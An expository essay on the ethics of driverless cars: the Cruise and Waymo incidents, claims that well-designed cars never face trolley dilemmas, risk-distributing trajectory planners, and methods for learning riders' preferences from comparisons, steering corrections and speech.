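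A crash on the night of 2 October 2023 ended Cruise's service in San Francisco. A car driven by a human hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then followed a rule to pull over after a collision and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet towards the side of the road.

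Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it is disastrous if somebody is under the car. Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

The ethical question here was how sure a car should be that nobody is trapped before it moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car left in the lane has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a second crash, and that such a crash would be as bad as dragging someone. The car should then move only if it is more than 99.8% certain that nobody is underneath. Cruise's engineers had already answered this question by writing the rule, whether or not they thought of it that way. The company later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after such a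 collision.

The scenarios in Millar's tunnel problem and the Moral Machine end at the moment of impact. In the San Francisco crash, the decision that most needed changing came after the impact, when the car had stopped and had time to wait for help.

### School buses and fire engines

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to wait while a bus's red lights are flashing. Waymo changed its software and issued a recall in December 2025, but the school district recorded further violations in 2026.

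The car faced no moral dilemma, because legislators had already decided that a child's safety justifies the delay. The planner only had to recognise the bus and wait. The important decisions were about engineering and supervision. Waymo had to decide how reliably the software must identify a stopped bus before the cars could share the road with one, and whether to keep driving during school hours while the fix was unproven. These decisions applied to the whole fleet, so a mistake in one car was likely to recur in others.

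A car that blocks an emergency vehicle can cause harm without hitting anyone. In April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish truck. An empty Cruise car coming the other way stopped and stayed there, where a person would probably have reversed. The engine got through only after the truck's driver came back and moved the truck. In 2023, the city's fire department logged dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

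Stopping is usually the safest choice for the people a car can detect. In these cases, though, the person at risk may be in a burning building several streets away, beyond the range of the car's sensors. The engineers have to decide beforehand how a car that would normally wait should respond to a siren, and when it may reverse or mount a kerb to make room. The company also decides how quickly a remote worker must respond when the car is stuck.

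Waymo's comparison counts collisions, so it would not record such a delay. Infobae reports a broader criticism from Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### The claim that a well-designed car never has to choose

Many engineers think the dilemma should never arise. David Twohig, a former head of future vehicles at Waymo, makes this argument in an interview quoted in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He says journalists and philosophers discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten, but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into that position or react too late. Caradisiac adds that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also rejects the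 premise of the trolley problem.

Twohig is right that good design prevents many emergencies. A car that slows down beside parked vehicles will less often meet a child it can't stop for. But "never" is too strong, because other people also create emergencies. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every collision. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of them. In the other 18%, the cars still collided, although the software hadn't caused the emergency.

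Further examples come from real traffic. The woman in San Francisco landed in front of the Cruise taxi because somebody else had hit her. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a driver who cut in front of a Waymo car and immediately braked, apparently on purpose. When Waymo simulated what would have happened without the test driver, its car hit the one ahead. This was the only collision of that kind, real or simulated, in 6.1 million miles of supervised testing.

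An unavoidable crash is a dilemma only if the car has another option that would harm someone else, and enough control to carry it out. In the cutting-in case, braking as hard as possible may have been the best response. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell onto the road and died after an oncoming car hit him. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car could have saved him by endangering anyone else.

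Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in the crash files had nobody aboard. Millar's tunnel problem is easy to answer for an empty car, which should hit the wall. An empty car also cannot face a dilemma between passengers and pedestrians, the kind that made up much of the Moral Machine, although it might still have to choose between two people outside it.

No driverless car chose one victim over another in any of these incidents. The crash studies do not show whether this has happened elsewhere, because they sort crashes by how the vehicles were moving and what they hit. Waymo's record gives a rough upper limit. If every trolley-style crash kills or seriously injures someone, Waymo's cars had at most about three in 271 million miles, among the crashes the company counted. The limit would be much higher if trolley-style crashes also included choices between minor injuries.

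Finding no case in so few miles is also weak evidence that dilemmas never happen. At Freewheeling's hypothetical rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles, Waymo would have had only about a 2% chance of encountering one by June 2026. The incidents are better evidence that developers already face many moral choices about caution, waiting and when to move, and that they have caused known harm by getting some of them wrong.

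### What a crash report leaves out

A crash report might not show that a car chose between two people. Suppose a car swerves away from a pedestrian and hits a cyclist. The report will record that it hit a cyclist while changing course. The planner may have compared the two risks and accepted the one to the cyclist, which would be a moral choice, or the perception system may have missed the cyclist, which would be a technical failure. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the paths the planner rejected, their scores and the predictions behind those scores.

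If the same car passes close to the cyclist without touching him, crash databases don't record the risk to him. Waymo's comparison also omits crashes in which its car made no contact, even if someone alleged that the car had contributed. Waymo has a fair reason for this, since police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too. But if a Waymo car avoided a collision by forcing two other vehicles to collide, the comparison would not count that crash against Waymo.

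Employees of the companies that run the cars write the crash reports. Jang checked their written accounts against the separate boxes that operators must fill in on the same form. Among crashes in which an airbag had deployed, 18% of the accounts neither mentioned this nor gave any other sign that the crash was serious enough to report to the police. The wording of the accounts also influenced the language model that classified them. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model, working from the accounts, classified only 7 of these that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main analysis of rear-end crashes.

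Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the October 2023 crash didn't mention that the taxi had dragged the woman. Anyone relying on those reports would have concluded that the taxi had stopped after an accident someone else had started, and would have had no reason to question the rule about pulling over. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Some judgements would be visible only across thousands of trips. A car that brakes hard whenever a pedestrian might step out protects pedestrians but puts its passengers and the people in the car behind at more risk. Waymo's crash record partly fits this pattern, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93% and front-to-rear ones by only 48%. It also fits a simpler explanation, that careful driving cannot stop other drivers from hitting a car from behind. Jang found no sign that abrupt braking caused the rear-end crashes,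 but had data only on crashes. A better test would count how often the cars brake for pedestrians who then stay on the kerb, and measure how close the vehicle behind comes each time.

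## Testing how a planner distributes risk

Crash records leave out near misses, but in simulation researchers can calculate how much risk each path places on each road user. Risk is again probability multiplied by harm. Testing planners this way follows Goodall's advice to use risk management, and it applies to ordinary driving as well as emergencies.

### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose an empty AV comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The AV can pass close to the cyclist or move further out, towards the oncoming car. These invented figures give the risks per 100,000 passes:

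| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| People in the oncoming car | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest risk to either party | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Gap between the two | 2.9 | 2.2 |

A planner that minimises total risk makes the close pass (3.5 against 3.8), while one that protects whoever faces the highest risk makes the wide pass (3.0 against 3.2). Both planners have the same information, and neither contains an engineering mistake. The close pass puts more than nine-tenths of the risk on the cyclist. The wide pass spreads the risk more evenly, but the total is slightly higher and most of it falls on people who were just driving the other way.

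### How a planner can score risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that combines several rules of this kind. For each possible path, the planner estimates the risk to every nearby road user.

A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of alternatives around it. The planner uses this prediction to estimate the probability that the car will collide with that road user at each moment. The estimate covers only uncertainty about what other people will do, so it leaves out mistakes in perception like those in the Tempe crash.

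Harm is a number from 0 to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed, which for road user A in a collision with road user B is:

Δv of A = (mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)) × √(vA² + vB² − 2·vA·vB·cos α)

Here vA and vB are the two speeds and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with his bicycle, his speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula turns this change into harm:

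H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash data, using the probability of a serious injury as their measure of harm. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They used separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, and deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

The planner takes the highest risk along a path as the risk of the whole path. It then combines four terms into a cost:

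- The first term is the average risk across all road users, which stands for total risk.
- The equality term is the average gap between the risks of any two road users.
- The worst-off term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility term reduces the cost of putting someone at risk if that person helped to create the danger.

The worst-off term differs from the rule in the cyclist example because it uses harm instead of risk. Suppose a collision would do harm of 0.4 to the cyclist and 0.6 to the people in the oncoming car. Per 100,000 passes, the close pass has 8 collisions with the cyclist, a risk of 3.2 (8 × 0.4), and the wide pass has 5 with the oncoming car, a risk of 3.0 (5 × 0.6). Either pass could end in a head-on crash, so the greatest possible harm is 0.6 for both, and the worst-off term favours neither. The equality term favours the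 wide pass.

A road user can be responsible in three ways, by breaking a traffic rule, by driving a heavy vehicle that endangers others, or by having had more room to prevent the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash. Geisslinger and his co-authors say their formula never makes the car try to raise the risk to a responsible person for no benefit. But in the preprint, they divide the first term by the number of road users and leave the responsibility term undivided. With four road users, one of whom has a responsibility of 0.5, the two terms together would reward the car for endangering that person. The authors presumably meant to divide both terms.

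The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which it may exceed only if it has no acceptable alternative. With a limit of 2 per 100,000 for each party, both passes in the example would be too risky and the AV would wait behind the cyclist, as many careful drivers would. The researchers did not propose a value for the limit. They wanted society to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

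### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car.

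Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The two planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner put the AV at similar risk and others at clearly lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The ethical planner had chosen its paths to keep these same estimates low, so its good results on them are unsurprising. The simulated crashes are a more independent check. They mostly showed the same pattern, except that the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers blamed inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The experiment is good evidence that a planner can redistribute estimated risk as its designers intend, but weak evidence that this would injure fewer cyclists.

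In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the same harm formula and every term except responsibility to train a driving program by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the program for smooth progress towards its destination and aimed to keep its ethical cost below a limit. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

With the strictest limit, the average risk to other people was 0.071 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.398 for a program trained without any risk cost. A version that counted only the car's own risk lowered the average to 0.099, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from considering collision risk at all. A car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit.

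The training method also mattered. Li and Okhrin tested two simpler versions of the program, one without a memory of recent events and one without extra practice on rare, dangerous moments. In five of six comparisons, these versions put other people at more risk when trained with the ethical cost than with the selfish one. They attributed this to ineffective training. The result is a good reason to test how a car behaves instead of trusting the principles in its cost function.

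In one of their test scenarios, which closely resembles the cyclist example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The program without a risk cost and both simpler versions tried to overtake, while the full program stayed behind. However, to save computing time, the full program sets the probability of a collision to zero unless the outlines of the two road users overlap on their expected paths. A pass that should miss the cyclist by 20 centimetres therefore counts as no riskier than one that should miss him by two metres.

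Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, pointed out that two road users in the same encounter can face different risks. An AV may calculate that it has enough room to overtake through another driver's blind spot, but the other driver doesn't know what it will do. Their planner therefore estimates how uncertain other people are about the AV's movements, and includes that uncertainty in the risk from those people's point of view.

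The researchers compared an egoistic planner, an altruistic one that considered only other people's risk, and a collective one that averaged the two. Across 683 scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the AV than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't show whether overall risk fell, but the collective planner's combined risk was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's in every comparison. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk because it put its own car in considerable danger without making others consistently much safer than the collective planner did.

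In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. This is considerate driving, but it means that part of the fall in other people's risk may come from surprising them less, not from a lower chance of injuring them. The researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand, since methods for estimating what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. As in the earlier simulations, the other road users did not react to the car.

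Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner of Geisslinger and his co-authors for ignoring differences between road users in uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist and a car different values for the same collision.

### The choice of weights

Geisslinger and his co-authors used equal weights only as an example and left the actual weights to a future social consensus. Equal weights can decide a case, even though they may sound neutral. In the cyclist example, the close pass has an average risk of 1.75 and a gap of 2.9, while the wide pass has an average risk of 1.9 and a gap of 2.2. Adding average and gap with equal weights gives 4.65 for the close pass and 4.1 for the wide one, so the car takes the wide pass. It would stay close only if the gap had less than about a fifth of the weight given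 to average risk.

The harm estimates matter just as much. If an engineer raised the harm of hitting the cyclist from 0.4 to 0.46, the wide pass would have the lower total. A legislator could get the same result by making a cyclist's safety count for 15% more than a driver's. The car would behave identically after either change, even though the first looks like a technical correction and the second like a moral judgement.

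Even a technical estimate can involve moral choices. Older people are more likely to die in a collision, so a planner that ignores age will underestimate the harm to some of them. But accounting for age would mean treating people differently because of it, which Germany's ethics commission rejected. The formulas also give each vehicle a single risk value, so a bus counts the same whether it carries one person or forty.

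*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes ethical valence theory, a system that separates some of these judgements. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger when the likely injury is worse. Each person also has a valence, a weight that reflects how much priority society gives to their category, such as cyclists or children. A moral profile then determines how the car resolves conflicts between claims. Under one profile, the risk-averse altruist, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would seriously endanger the passenger.

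In the original theory, the car used valences only when every available action would harm someone or break a traffic rule. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extended them to ordinary driving. If the cyclist had a higher valence, the car would penalise being close to him more heavily, so it would slow down or leave more room. For unavoidable collisions, the paper proposed three rules. One minimises the greatest expected harm while trying to keep everyone else's expected harm below a danger threshold, another minimises the weighted total harm, and the third also penalises unequal distributions of harm.

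The theory still needs a definition of serious harm. The 2020 paper sets its thresholds at a change in speed of 25 km/h for a pedestrian and 28 km/h for a vehicle occupant in a head-on collision. The figures for people in vehicles come from belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, so they are a poor guide to what would injure a child in the back seat. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot know how its occupants are sitting or how well another vehicle will withstand the impact, and that its harm estimates will remain approximate.

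They suggest setting the weights by collecting standard cases, deciding what the car should do in each, and searching for weights that produce those choices. This would bring back trolley-style dilemmas as a way to calibrate the planner, and with them the problem of who decides the right answers. The 2023 paper concedes that programming a moral rule is easier than choosing one and justifying it to society.

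### Keeping the duties drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks a car should not weigh one person's injuries against another's. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he described a proposal, developed with Ford, that would give an AV the same duty of care as a human driver. The AV would have to follow traffic law unless breaking it was necessary to avoid a collision. It could cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nothing was coming, but it could not swerve into an oncoming car.

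In Gerdes's approach, if somebody runs a red light, the AV must do everything it can to avoid hitting that person without endangering anyone else. Lawlor similarly holds that a car should not swerve if doing so puts others at risk. The planner by Geisslinger and his co-authors differs because its responsibility term gives less weight to the safety of people who break the rules, whereas Gerdes's car must still take full care to avoid hitting them.

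Gerdes argues that a car could not reliably calculate the results of a collision anyway, because people's reactions and the effects of each impact are too uncertain. Evans and her co-authors admit limitations that support his argument. His proposal uses standards that courts have developed over a century of driving, so a company would not have to invent its own.

In the cyclist example, this car would presumably wait until the oncoming car had passed. But even a careful pass on an apparently empty road carries some risk, so a duty never to add risk would forbid all overtaking. Gerdes says the duty of care comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and a reasonable speed. Engineers still have to decide what counts as safe and reasonable, which is close to choosing a maximum acceptable risk. The principle also gives less guidance when a tree falls across the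 road, because no other road user created the conflict.

### Designing around conflicts

A car can pass a cyclist legally and with little risk of a collision, yet still frighten the cyclist. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) want developers to look for such problems before a car goes on the road. They define a value conflict as a situation in which every option compromises some relevant value, so the term covers everyday trade-offs as well as life-and-death dilemmas.

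In their method, developers make rough assumptions about what people value, model a typical encounter, and use simulation or a systematic search to find situations in which those values conflict. They then show these situations to the people affected and use the responses to revise both the model and the assumptions before repeating the search. For example, when developers show cyclists different legal ways to pass them, they may learn that spray from a wet road or the noise of the car makes a pass unpleasant. The risk figures in the cyclist example don't measure this discomfort.

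The results would help define a value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain specifies the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle on its own. The value-aligned version also specifies which values take priority and when the car should hand a decision to a person. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by the same researchers, suggests that punctuality may matter more than saving energy to a passenger on the way to an important meeting, while saving energy might matter more on a leisure trip.

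The article also describes a dog running in front of a car. The car can hit the dog, swerve towards an oncoming car that may make room, or steer into a roadside barrier. According to the article, the last two options risk only material damage. That is doubtful, because either could injure people. The choice depends largely on how that risk is estimated. Most people would probably want to spare the dog if swerving could only dent the car, but far fewer would if it might kill another driver.

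Rakow and colleagues propose a design process but report no trial of it. They also leave open how often a car may set a value aside before it counts as misaligned. One rule they suggest is that a car might put the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance it drives. A car could easily satisfy a similar rule for cyclists' comfort by leaving plenty of room on wide, empty roads, while still squeezing past cyclists on narrow roads, where they need the room most.

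## Learning from comparisons, corrections and spoken feedback

The risk-based planners need weights, and most of their designers left that choice to society. The people who use a car could supply some of the weights by comparing clips of driving, correcting the steering or saying what they want. Giving this feedback takes effort, so researchers have looked for ways to learn a lot from a little of it. They have worked mostly in simulators and mostly on driving style, such as speed, smoothness and following distance.

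Driving style sometimes involves morality. A rider who wants gentler braking is thinking of her own comfort. If she wants the car to leave cyclists more room, she may care about the cyclists or find close passes frightening. Shown two clips of a car passing a cyclist, she would choose the wider pass for either reason. To learn how much she cares about the cyclist, a researcher would have to offer her a wider pass that makes her trip longer but no safer or calmer for her.

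### Choosing the next question

People struggle to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre, so in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues asked them to choose between two paths instead. Their program used active preference learning, which means it used the earlier answers to decide which two paths to show next.

The program describes each path by its features and estimates how much weight the user gives to each one. For example, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses seven features: distance from the centre of the lane, distance from the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and not driving backwards. The program assigns a probability to every candidate set of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer.

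Suppose that only the weight on clearance is unknown, and that it is either 0.5 or 2. The program starts by giving each value a probability of 50%. It shows the user a close pass and a wide pass that differ by one unit of clearance and nothing else, and she picks the wide one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a user whose weight is 0.5 would do this with probability 0.62, and a user whose weight is 2 would do it with probability 0.88. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

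P(weight is 2, given her choice) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.62) ≈ 0.59

Three such choices raise the probability to about 74%. If she then picked the close pass, it would fall to about 47%, because a user whose weight is 2 would make that choice only 12% of the time. One surprising answer can cancel three expected ones, even if the user clicked on the wrong clip.

This question was weak because both candidate weights predicted the same answer. Suppose the program already knows how much the user dislikes delay, and it adds enough delay to the wide pass to lower its score by 1.25 points. With a weight of 0.5, the extra clearance would add only 0.5 points, so she would probably prefer the close pass. With a weight of 2, it would add 2 points, so she would probably prefer the wide one. Whichever she picks, the probability of one candidate rises to 68%. The new question also tests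 her values more directly, because she has to give up some time to leave the cyclist more room.

The program by Sadigh and colleagues builds pairs of paths that a car could physically drive, in scenes with other moving vehicles. In simulated driving, it found the desired weights faster than programs that did not actively choose their questions or did not build new paths.

### Questions that people can answer

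The program compares possible questions by volume removed, the share of the total probability that an answer is expected to take away from the candidates before rescaling. In *Asking Easy Questions*, a 2019 robotics conference paper, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found a flaw in this measure. If the program shows the user the same clip twice, every candidate predicts each answer with probability 0.5, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. This removes half of the total, the highest score a two-way question can get. But rescaling returns every probability to its previous value, so the program learns nothing from the answer.

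The measure had worked in practice only because the software that searches for the best question tends to stop at a different one before reaching this useless optimum. Even so, the measure can produce nearly identical pairs. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second. It might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a question that splits the range in half but is almost impossible for a person to answer.

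They replaced volume removed with information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the user's answer minus the user's own uncertainty when she answers. For two identical clips, both quantities are one bit, so the gain is zero. In the ideal question, the program cannot predict at all which clip the user will pick, but the user has no doubt. In the clearance example, if the program doubled both the extra clearance and the extra delay of the wide pass, it would be just as unsure of her answer, but her preference would be twice as strong. A single answer would then raise the probability of one candidate to 82%.

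Bıyık and his co-authors also let users answer "about equal" and made the program stop when another question was no longer worth asking. In simulations that included driving, their program learned faster than one that chose questions by volume removal. Users also found its questions easier.

A choice between two clips doesn't show why the person made it, so Basu, Singhal and Dragan also asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. They simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 questions each. The program that asked for reasons assigned a higher probability to the true weights and chose paths closer to what the simulated users wanted. In a later laboratory study, people preferred how a car drove when it was trained this way rather than on comparisons alone.

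A few people in a pilot were also more consistent when the program asked for reasons. The researchers estimated a consistency coefficient of 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons with reasons. If one path is really better by one point, a person with the first coefficient picks it 83% of the time and a person with the second more than 99%. Giving reasons may have made people think harder, but the program that asked for reasons also chose pairs that were easier to compare because they differed in only a few features.

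Asking for reasons would help less with the riders who preferred the wide pass in the first section's cyclist example. Clearance accounts for 4 of the 7 points at stake if their closeness penalty is 8, and for 2 of the 3 if they just don't mind crossing the line. Most riders would name clearance either way, so their answers would do little to show which explanation is right.

All these programs learn in question sessions, so the user has to set aside time to answer before the car can change. They mostly learn driving style. Of the seven features that Basu, Singhal and Dragan used, only distance from other cars refers to other road users.

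### How people drive and how they want to be driven

A car could avoid asking questions by copying its owner's driving. Many researchers had assumed owners would want this. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption with 15 students. Each drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator repeated some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

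The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was theirs. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the manoeuvres and smoothed out jerky steering, because people in a pilot had recognised their own struggles with the controls. They measured how defensive each style was from features such as the distance to the car in front, the speed in turns and how early the driver braked before a junction.

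Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. On average, participants preferred more defensive driving than their own, but the difference was clear in only two of the tasks. In a task that involved changing lanes behind a slowing car, several participants had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and participants on average preferred a more aggressive style. One of these cautious drivers, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

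On each task, between 80% and 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs. But between 46% and 67% picked the wrong style as their own, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only 0.40. The researchers concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

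Participants may instead have liked a ride first and then assumed that they drove that way, since they rated how much they liked it and how much it resembled their driving in the same interview. The evidence fits this explanation equally well. The main statistical test also counted each participant's preferences on the four tasks separately, about 60 in all, which probably makes the result look stronger than a sample of 15 people justifies. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the braking or the turns, and participants could choose only among four styles.

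Still, the study gives a good reason not to learn a user's preferences from her driving alone. A program that inferred weights from the participants' driving would often have produced a car they liked less than one of the alternatives. Asking them to compare rides would have avoided this mistake, though their answers would still have covered only driving style. The study doesn't show whether people wanted a more defensive car for their own sake or for other people's. A car may also need different weights for different situations, since the gap between how people drove and how they wanted the car to drive varied from task to task.

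### Combining a correction with words

A person supervising a car can also give feedback by moving the wheel. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *QuickLAP* that such a correction specifies the movement precisely but leaves the reason for it ambiguous. Suppose a driver steers away from some traffic cones. The car is now further from the cones but also further from the centre of its lane. A program that learns only from the steering will change the weights it gives to both distances, as if the driver also liked being off-centre.

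QuickLAP uses the driver's words to decide which change she meant. When she says "Stay away from the cones!", a language model first lists the features her words refer to. A second call to the model suggests how much each weight should change and how confident it is. The model also receives a description of the scene and of what the steering changed, which helps it interpret vague remarks. For each feature, the program then calculates:

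new weight = old weight + (v × f + s) / (p × v + 1)

Here f is how much the correction changed the feature, and s is the change in weight that the language model suggests. v is large when the model's confidence in s is low, and p is large when the driver's words had nothing to do with the feature, which keeps the weight close to its old value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correction adds one unit of distance from the cones (f = 1) and the model's suggested increase in that weight is 2. Let p be 1 for a feature the driver mentioned. If her words are clear and v is 0.25, the weight rises by 1.8, close to the model's suggestion. If she only says "Be careful" and v is 4, it rises by 1.2, closer to the change of 1 based on the steering alone. The same correction takes the car one unit away from the lane's centre (f = −1). She didn't mention this, so p is 100 and s is 0. With v at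 4, the weight on staying centred falls by only 0.01, whereas it would have fallen by 1 without her words.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated drivers whose true weights they knew. In 600 runs, a car met various combinations of cones, puddles and other vehicles. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and true weights, after putting both on the same scale. In a scene with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 when the program learned from steering alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. When the program used the words only to decide which features the steering should affect, the error was 0.30. The researchers claim in the abstract that QuickLAP cut errors by over 70% in both driving and a robot-arm task, but the paper's simulated robot-arm figures show a drop of only about 56%.

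The steering seemed almost unnecessary in these simulations. In the most crowded scene, a version that updated the weights from the language model's suggestions alone had an error of 0.202, compared with 0.206 for the full method. But the simulated drivers used phrases that closely matched the program's features, such as "Steer clear of the cone".

The researchers then gave 15 non-experts a gaming wheel and a microphone. Participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature. One said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. With this messier feedback, the full method had a lower error than words alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more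 predictable. With 15 people and this many comparisons, some of the differences could easily be due to chance, although they all favour the full method.

QuickLAP learns during use, so each correction changes how the car drives afterwards. In the studies, recording and transcribing the speech and calling the language model took roughly three to six seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 40 to 80 metres in that time, so the driver has to steer around the cone in front of her herself, and the new weights apply to the next one. The researchers expect to bring the delay below a second.

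However, the experiment tested whether people could teach the program a given preference, not whether it could discover their own values. Before each session, the researchers showed participants how the car ought to drive and asked them to teach it that behaviour. This let the researchers measure errors, since they knew the right answer. The program could also adjust only features that its designers had listed. If spray was not on the list, the program would have no matching weight to adjust when a driver said "Don't splash the cyclist".

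### Changing the setting without retraining

QuickLAP treats the driver's preferences as fixed throughout a session. Her preferences may well change between trips, for example if she is late for work in the morning and carsick in the evening. With many learning methods, engineers would have to retrain the driving software for each new set of weights. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a single network that takes the weights as input, along with the camera image, speed limit and route.

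The user sets four weights, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. During training, the researchers drew a new random combination at the start of each simulated drive, so the network had to learn to drive under all of them. A separate reward for basic driving, which did not depend on the weights, encouraged progress along the route and penalised collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and speeding.

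In CARLA, the simulator that TrolleyMod also uses, the network responded to the settings as intended. Over 480 drives, the car moved more smoothly when comfort had more weight and faster when speed did. On a right turn at a junction, it reached about 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed, and averaged about 2 with all the weight on comfort. Its sideways acceleration was 4.2 metres per second squared on the aggressive setting and 0.9 on the comfortable one.

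The driving was poor. Across seven test routes of 300 to 800 metres, the best version completed 57% of the route on average and scored 42 out of 100 on a standard measure that also penalises collisions and other infractions. It did not have to obey traffic lights. Surmann and colleagues call its navigation robust, which overstates the results. The experiment supports the narrower claim that one network can change its driving style on request.

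The network did all its learning beforehand, and on the road it only uses the setting it is given, so the car learned nothing from its user. No people took part in the study. Someone still has to choose the numbers, and a passenger is unlikely to know whether she wants 0.3 or 0.5 for comfort. Active preference learning could find suitable numbers from a few comparisons, and the network could then apply them immediately, but Surmann and his co-authors did not test this combination.

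The four weights describe driving style, and none of them sets how much priority the car gives to people outside it. Those people may still be affected, because an aggressive setting rewards hard acceleration and sharp turns. Keeping the reward for basic driving constant does not guarantee equal safety at every setting, since the network may trade some of that reward for more of the others. The researchers compared collision rates only as averages over all settings, which would hide a rise in collisions at the aggressive setting.

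### Reading the passenger's reactions

*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for AI systems, meant to let users change a system's priorities without touching a control. Its examples do not include cars. Before anyone uses the system, developers train a range of policies, each the best available for some balance between objectives. The system starts with a default policy and monitors the user's reactions, such as facial expressions or sounds. If a reaction suggests something is wrong, the system switches to a policy with a different balance.

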